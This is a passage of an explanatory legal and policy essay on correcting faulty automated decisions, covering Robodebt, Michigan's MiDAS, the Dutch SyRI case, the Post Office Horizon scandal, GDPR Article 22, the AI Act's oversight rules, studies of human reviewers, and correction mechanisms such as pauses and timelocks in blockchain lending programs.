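Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives $7,800. She then finds a job, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. The tax office has only her total earnings for the year, $26,000, which average $1,000 a fortnight.

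| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,275 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,525 |

Income averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the later public inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are especially unlikely to do so, because their academic year doesn't match the tax year.

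The department wrote to people whose figures did not match and asked them to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it treated the averaged figure as proof and collected the debt from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Some supposed overpayments went back to 2010–11, so people needed payslips that were years old. The law required the department to show that a debt existed, but the scheme moved that burden onto the alleged debtor.

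In 2014, in-house lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not fit the statute, which depended on actual fortnightly income. According to an inquiry finding quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Members of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions then repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them.

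In 2019, lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid looked for a case that would test the legality of income averaging. The department cancelled their first client's debt before a judge could rule on it. It had taken the tax refund of their second client, Deanna Amato, toward a debt of about $2,750, which fell to $1.48 once the department used her actual earnings. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for the averaged debt, and the judge made orders to that effect without a trial.

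By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, and had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay the money and to pay about $112 million more in a class action settlement, which a judge approved in June 2021. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. With these documents, the claimants could allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. They applied to reopen the settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to a new one in September 2025.

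Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 and called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier sums, including $475 million in compensation. People from whom it collected more than they owed can take a fixed $1,750. Others who received an averaged debt can take $1,000 if they show it caused them loss. Both groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, and some relatives of people whose deaths were linked to a debt can also claim. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

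### Michigan's fraud software

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by 2015 and that its error rate reached 93%. That rate came from an early review of about 22,000 cases. After reviewing all the cases, the agency found that about 85% of the fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of those involving staff.

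Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June before properly considering his protest. In September 2015 it reviewed his evidence and declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. Teddy Broe missed the deadline to protest because the agency had sent its notices only to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He also eventually got his money back.

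Bauserman's class action, filed for people who had lost property without proper notice or a hearing, continued after the refunds. Michigan's constitution guarantees due process but doesn't say whether people can claim damages when the state violates it. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that they can, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weighed several factors before allowing damages, and thought the claimants failed it. The court ruled before any trial, so it assumed the claimants' account was true.

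A refund, unlike damages, would not compensate people who had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt or failed credit checks while the agency held their money. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, less than a tenth of those wrongly accused. According to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), the settlement covered people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves.

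The agency also faced a second class action for collecting alleged overpayments before it had dealt with people's protests. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for those claims. The unfairness in this case came from the order of the agency's steps, so it would have been the same if clerks had sent the demands.

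### Software the government would not explain

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined up to 17 categories of data, such as tax, housing and benefit records, to look for signs of fraud. Each indicator was worth a number of points, and anyone whose total passed a threshold could become the subject of a risk report. SyRI did not cut off anyone's benefits, but officials could use a risk report for up to 20 months. The law did not require anyone to tell people that such a report existed.

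The Hague District Court struck down the provisions behind SyRI in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), after privacy and civil rights groups sued. The government said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but refused to disclose the indicators or the model because people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges found that they could not check the government's description, and that a person could hardly defend herself against a risk report. SyRI had been used only in poorer districts, and without seeing the model nobody could rule out that it singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background.

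The judges based their ruling on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's rules on automated decisions. They accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify a system of this kind and rejected the argument that SyRI had to prove its effectiveness first. They had no evidence that any particular risk report was wrong. The government lost because it had kept secret the information the judges needed to weigh the intrusion against the benefit.

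Italian judges dealt with a similar refusal in cases about teachers. After a 2015 reform, the education ministry used software to assign tens of thousands of teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent to distant provinces while colleagues ranked below them got the places they had asked for, and the ministry couldn't explain why.

An administrative court in Rome held in 2019 that software could never replace an official's judgement in an administrative procedure. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took the opposite view that year in three rulings described by MediaLaws. It welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, where software can be quicker and more even-handed than officials. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in another form, so the agency must be able to explain it and a judge must be able to review it fully. In December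 it added that software should not be the only basis for a decision that affects someone and should not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as a reason for not explaining the algorithm, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power must accept the transparency this requires.

The ministry lost because it couldn't show how the software had matched teachers to posts. The teachers did not have to find the error in the code. This puts the burden on the side that has the information, and the burden is fairly light for an agency that understands its own software well enough to describe it. It would be much harder to meet with a system based on a language model, whose makers often can't explain why it gave one answer and not another.

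Even a favourable rule helps claimants only if they sue in the right court. Marongiu's *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* describes a ruling on the ministry's software for assigning substitute teachers. The judges held that the ministry acts as an employer when it uses the software, so disputes about it belong in the ordinary courts.

### A letter nobody had read

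Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official discussed the debt with Pintarich in December 2014, then typed details into a template for bulk letters. A computer system produced and posted the letter, which the official never read. The letter said the office would accept $839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later said the letter was a mistake and waived only a small part of the interest.

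In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle everything, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion in one's mind and then expressing it. The official had not reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to bind the office. The judges also refused to let Pintarich argue at that late stage that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal.

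Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, thought the usual picture of a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the office's act was part of its normal practice and whether the public would regard it as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its official had privately meant. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies were automating more of their work.

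Kerr has the better argument. Applied strictly, the majority's test means that software acting alone never makes a decision unless a statute provides that it does. Some Australian statutes do, including the social security statute, but without such a provision a person might have nothing to challenge. The ruling also divides the risk of error unevenly. Pintarich could not rely on a computer-generated letter that favoured him, while hundreds of thousands of Robodebt recipients paid because of automatically generated notices. Air Canada, a private company, had to compensate a customer who relied on its chatbot.

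### Horizon

In the British Post Office affair, courts wrongly trusted accounting software. Post Office branches began using Horizon, a system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. They also had to sign off the accounts to keep trading, and they risked a charge of false accounting if they signed figures they knew were wrong. The state-owned Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Together, the Post Office and public prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions, many over money that had never gone missing.

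A change in the law of evidence made it easier for English prosecutors to rely on computer records. They once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission advised that it caused trouble in routine cases and did little to expose errors. Courts fell back on an older presumption, used for devices like traffic lights, that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

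Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records a subpostmaster needed to show a fault in Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked several times for more of these records before her trial, but her requests looked speculative because she could not already identify a fault. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not tell the people convicted with the help of his evidence.

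In December 2019, in a civil claim by 555 subpostmasters, Justice Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of 39 people in April 2021. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions, partly because many subpostmasters no longer wanted to go to court.

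In January 2024 a television drama made the Horizon affair a national scandal. That May, Parliament passed an act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met certain conditions, mainly that the offence concerned a branch using Horizon and that the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service had brought the case. Scotland passed its own act. Ministers admitted that this would clear some guilty people, and lawyers worried about a legislature cancelling court verdicts. The alternative was for courts to hear hundreds of appeals from elderly people, and some of those convicted had already died.

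The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, and the call for evidence closed that April with the rule still in place. Restoring the old requirement would make prosecutors prove the reliability of many ordinary devices that nobody doubts. Some lawyers have proposed a narrower rule, under which anyone relying on software would have to disclose its known faults, audits and records of changes, and prove that it is reliable if those raise doubts. That would have helped Misra, who had difficulty getting access to the records. The ministry suggested excluding simple digital records, such as text messages and photographs, from any change, which would limit the extra work.

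### How long correction took

| System | In use from | Stopped or discredited | What brought this about |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Public criticism and lawsuits |
| Italian teacher postings | 2016 | 2019 | Claims by teachers |
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2019 | A test case on averaging |
| SyRI | 2014 (statute) | 2020 | A claim by campaign groups |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2019; convictions quashed from 2020 | A group claim, then a television drama |

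Compensation can take many years. The class in *Bauserman* waited more than eight years from the first filing, and the last Robodebt payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Robodebt and MiDAS kept running while individuals won their challenges, because a tribunal could cancel one debt, or an agency could refund one taxpayer, without anyone having to change the program. Refunding a claimant with a strong case was the cheapest response, and it also removed the person best placed to challenge the method. Courts had more effect when a case concerned the method or the legislation behind it. The Dutch groups that challenged SyRI got their ruling less than two years after suing, without having to show that the system had wronged any particular person.

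Lack of information was the other obstacle. Australian officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, and the Post Office had its barrister's warning six years before Fraser's judgment, but the people affected learned of this only after litigation or an inquiry forced the release of the documents. These cases show how slow correction can be when an agency resists, but because they are the ones that became scandals, they are a poor guide to how often government software goes wrong.

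### Laws and cases since 2025

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a single legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended giving a body the power to audit these systems. The Australian government consulted on a framework from late 2024 into 2025.

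In another Australian case, Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider whether it was appropriate to cancel the payments of jobseekers who had missed their obligations. The software went on cancelling payments automatically, and the agencies took more than a year to notice. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people this way.

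Italy has written part of the Council of State's approach into legislation. Its 2023 public procurement code requires automated decisions to be understandable, checkable by a person and non-discriminatory. Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on AI, allows public bodies to use AI to support their decisions but leaves responsibility with a named human official. However, Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) note that Italy's main statute on digital administration still does not define an automated decision, although agencies make them.

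The Netherlands has moved in the other direction with a statute that began to take effect in 2025 and lets certain groups of public bodies pool and analyse personal data. Critics named it "Super SyRI". Its defenders say it sets out purposes and safeguards in more detail than the old legislation did. The Hague judges had left room for such a law, since they had objected to the lack of safeguards and not to data matching itself.

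In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use AI for high-impact decisions, such as those on benefits. An agency that cannot meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. But the memorandum gives people who lose benefits no new right to sue, and a later one can replace it.

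In Austria, a challenge to one automated decision could stop an agency from using the software on anyone. *Case 3* (2026), part of a comparative study of automated administrative decisions, considers how courts would treat an irrational recruitment system. An Austrian administrative court that doubts whether the software can produce the reasons the law requires may refer the statute authorizing its use to the Constitutional Court before deciding the case. If the Constitutional Court strikes down the statute, the agency loses its legal basis for using the software.

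## Does a right to human review correct automated decisions?

People who challenge government software in court can wait years, and most people with a small loss never sue. European data protection law offers a cheaper remedy, the right to have a person review the decision. An early version of the idea appeared in a French law of January 1978, which stopped courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An EU directive extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, and Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, continues it.

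### Article 22, clause by clause

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, and the bank's software refuses her within seconds.

| Clause | What it provides | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| 22(1) | A right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way | The GDPR gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example |
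| 22(2) | Three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented | The bank will probably rely on the contract exception or ask for her consent |
| 22(3) | Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision | She can ask an employee to reconsider |
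| 22(4) | Stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | The bank needs her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest laid down in law, to use her medical history |

The right to human review under EU data protection law covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a person's part in the decision must be meaningful, not a token review, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee simply approves every score.

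Human review can therefore happen at two points. If a person really makes the decision before it takes effect, Article 22 does not apply. If software makes it, the woman can usually ask for a person to reconsider it afterwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the British data protection regulator, calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?* An organisation with human involvement doesn't have to offer human intervention, so organisations have a reason to claim that a person was involved.

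Article 22 would do little for the borrower in the wrong-price loan. Even if it entitled her to human intervention, no one could return her tokens from a lending program that nobody controls.

### When a score is the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA rated her poorly. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

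In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have had the score explained, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank had not calculated it.

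The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22(3) does not mention that exception, but the CJEU held that such a law must also give people at least the right to human intervention and the right to challenge the decision.

The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a bank clerk's, although it doesn't define "strongly". It clearly applies to a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is much less clear whether it applies to one that refuses 60% of them after looking at their bank statements.

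### An explanation she can use

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the Vienna authority enforcing the order decided that the agency had already done enough.

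In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she had in fact lived there for five years, she could then point out the error.

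The agency had also invoked trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must hand the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Italian judges in the teachers' cases had rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse altogether, but those cases concerned the exercise of public power.

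### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most such decisions. They must tell people about a significant decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and organisations cannot make automated decisions on the basis of recognised legitimate interests, a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

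The ICO described the change in British law as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. An automated decision outside the exceptions is unlawful in the EU whether or not anyone objects, but in Britain it is usually lawful and is corrected only if somebody asks. An advantage of the British rule is that organisations don't need to collect consent that means little because the applicant has no real choice.

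The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify in regulations what does or doesn't qualify. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts something as a decision only if the system evaluates a person's information. This excludes software that applies a rule somebody has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. On that reading, a benefits formula might seem to fall outside the right, although the same guidance lists benefits and tax liabilities among the decisions with legal effects. This needs a clear answer because Robodebt applied one fixed and unlawful rule to everybody.

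The guidance was not final when the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, a change the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their results, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary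 competence, training and authority.

Article 86 gives someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that people make with the help of the software, which Article 22 leaves out. But it does not entitle the affected person to a new decision.

Most people cannot use these rules yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 is among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different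 chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those are postponed too, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it until they apply.

The data protection half of the package has moved more slowly. Rijo writes that the Commission tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. As of early December 2026, Article 22 therefore still reads as it did in 2018.

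### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

All these laws assume that a human reviewer will notice and correct a wrong result. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the requirements of 41 human oversight policies with evidence on how people behave, and concluded that reviewers mostly cannot do the job, since they accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. He also thinks these policies do harm, because an agency can defend faulty software by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses such software, Green would require it to show that the software suits the task and that the planned review works, and then to get public approval.

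Psychologists had noticed the problem in cockpits long before. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated plane, some with a computer meant to alert them to events. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of those same events.

Clerks in Polish job centres could override an automated decision but rarely did. From 2014 the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on a short interview. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group got very little. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the result in 0.58% of cases. The clerks lacked time, feared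 trouble with their supervisors and thought the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. When somebody reports suspected child neglect or abuse there, software scores the case from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to investigate. For a while, a fault gave the software wrong data, so it displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other reasons to doubt the scores. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton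 and colleagues later found that staff decisions also reduced the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that following the software alone would have produced.

Michigan's fraud software falls between the two. Its findings were wrong about half as often when an employee was involved, though part of the difference may come from which cases reached an employee. Almost half of the findings that involved an employee were still wrong.

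#### Judges and bail

Two American studies of bail reached different conclusions. One of them, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined judges who could override a program's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the economists could compare the judges' results even though nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the program on both accuracy and fairness.

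The second study used an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score in a randomly chosen share of 1,891 cases. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) that seeing the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. Decisions made by the score alone, or by a language model, would have been less accurate.

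These results are less contradictory than they look. A reviewer improves on software only by being right more often when the two disagree. In the first study, one judge in ten did so, while in Dane County the judges as a group were more accurate than the score.

#### Recent experiments

In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers deliberately gave people wrong or biased advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), and Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues studied hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

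| Study | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre | 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany | Chose between applicants, with advice from fair or discriminatory software | Followed both kinds of advice equally often |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people online | Chose candidates for 16 occupations, with advice that favoured one race | Followed severely biased advice up to 90% of the time |
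| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors in Pakistan, trained to use AI | Diagnosed six written cases; half the doctors saw ChatGPT advice with errors in three | Scored 73%, against 85% for doctors whose advice had no errors |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people | Solved puzzles with a chatbot secretly set to give right or wrong answers | 25 points better than people without a chatbot when it was right, 15 points worse when it was wrong |

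None of these participants made decisions about a real person, and few doctors took part. The chatbots are also older than today's best models, which make fewer mistakes of this kind. Reviewers therefore have less to correct now, but people probably check less carefully when the software is nearly always right. The doctors' result is the most worrying for the AI Act, because the Act relies on trained people and these doctors had been trained.

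### Why the results differ

The reviewer's knowledge seems to matter most, since a reviewer who sees only the score and the data that produced it has little to add. The Allegheny workers had spoken to the person reporting the family and could look up the family's records, and Angelova and her co-authors found that the most successful judges drew more on relevant information the program lacked. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, but it did better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI.

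This is a reason to expect more of review after a complaint than of review beforehand, because the person complaining can supply the missing fact. The woman in the Robodebt example could have produced payslips showing she earned nothing while on the benefit. Platforms reversed 30% of the content decisions that users appealed to them in Europe, far above the Polish clerks' 0.58%, though people mostly appeal decisions that look wrong. Nearly all the experiments test review beforehand, so they provide little evidence about the right in Article 22(3). That right's main weakness is that it helps only those who use it.

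Human review also corrects wrong facts better than wrong rules. An employee instructed to average people's income will average it again when reviewing a decision. Someone outside the agency has to be able to say the rule is unlawful, as the Australian tribunal members did.

Reviewers can miss errors when they have little time. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Reading them all at three minutes each would take one manager 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Employers often use recruitment software to save time on jobs with many applicants, and carefully reviewing every application would use up the time saved.

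Reviewers also have personal reasons to agree with the software. If a loan officer approves someone the software rejected and the customer defaults, the officer is on record as responsible. If the officer lets a wrong refusal stand, the customer goes elsewhere and nobody discovers the mistake. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants did better overall, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

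Special trust in machines may not explain all of this, because the evidence that people have it is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. The Polish clerks might have deferred to a senior colleague as readily as they did to the software. If so, giving reviewers time and a way to disagree safely would help more than telling them to distrust computers.

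### Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Regulators have begun to look at what human reviewers actually do. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were low (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court had already found, in a case brought by individual drivers, that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in some deactivations.

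For *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO asked British employers how they used software that scores job applicants. Most said that managers made the decisions, but their documents often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. In the ICO's illustration, a manager trained to review everyone reads the applications marked green, looks at some marked amber and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager has made a human decision about the green applicants, but the red ones have been rejected by an automated decision. The employers had not realised that they were making automated decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. The ICO did not examine how many of the rejected applicants deserved better.

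Under the ICO's draft guidance, human review counts only if the reviewer understands the system's limits, considers the relevant information, and has the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This must be true of every decision, so occasional spot checks don't count, and neither does having helped to design the software. The ICO also expects organisations to keep a record of the reviewer's role.

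Records of how often reviewers overrule software are useful, but they can mislead because they don't show how often the software was wrong. Clerks who changed 0.58% of the Polish software's results corrected at most 6% of its mistakes if it was wrong about one person in ten, but could have corrected them all if it was wrong about one in 200. A better check is to slip in some cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless suitcase. A bank could do the same with loan applications. If a reviewer misses nearly all the planted errors, her review isn't an effective safeguard, even if she spends a long time on each file.

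## Can systems be built to accept lawful correction?

A bank employee who finds that a request was wrongly refused can reverse the decision, because the bank runs the software. On a public blockchain, short of a fork, nobody can correct a result unless the builders provided a way to do it. Builders can choose among several ways, but nearly all of them require every user to trust whoever holds the power to make corrections.

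### Pausing and freezing

The simplest mechanism for this is a pause function. The smart contract checks a stored setting before it acts, and rejects requests while a key holder has switched the setting to "paused".

A pause also stops honest users. In the wrong-price loan, suppose the builders suspect a fault in the price feed and pause the lending program for two days. During that time, the tokens really fall from $15,000 to $12,000. The borrower wants to repay but cannot do so during the pause. When the program restarts, a stranger repays the $10,000 and takes the tokens, so she loses $2,000 she could have kept. Builders can reduce the harm by accepting repayments during a pause, and by making every pause expire after a few days so that nobody can lock users in indefinitely.

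A freeze list, like those of the large stablecoin issuers, blocks only the addresses on it, but one address can hold many people's money. A lending program typically keeps all its depositors' tokens at a single address, so an issuer that froze that address to catch one thief would lock out every depositor.

### Keys and waiting periods

Upgrade keys allow more, including returning tokens to their owner. When several people share them, the number of signatures required is a compromise. Arbitrum requires nine of twelve, so a thief would need nine keys, but any four members who refuse or can't be reached can block a rescue. Oasis required only four of twelve, so a thief needed four keys and blocking a rescue took nine people. The number needed to steal and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the number of key holders. For a group of a given size, builders therefore can't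 make the keys harder to capture without making a rescue easier to block.

Many projects add a waiting period, often called a timelock. The code publishes an approved change but carries it out only after a set delay, such as a week, which gives users who dislike it time to withdraw. The delay also applies to repairs, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw is.

A waiting period before code changes also warns thieves. The court-ordered recovery from Oasis worked because the key holders could replace the code without notice. With a week's notice, the thief could have closed his account or cancelled the permission he had given Oasis.

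Builders can attach different delays to different powers. For example, a small group might be able to pause the program immediately, while changing its code takes a larger group and a week's wait. Someone who gained control of the pause key could then interrupt the service but not steal from it. But returning stolen tokens requires changing the code, and the thief has usually moved them before the wait ends.

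### Rules for emergencies

One user who replied to the Arbitrum Foundation's post about the Kelp freeze wanted a policy that states what justifies bypassing a vote and who may request a bypass, and that requires the council to report afterwards. Greenfield asked which milestones the network would have to reach before the council gave up the power.

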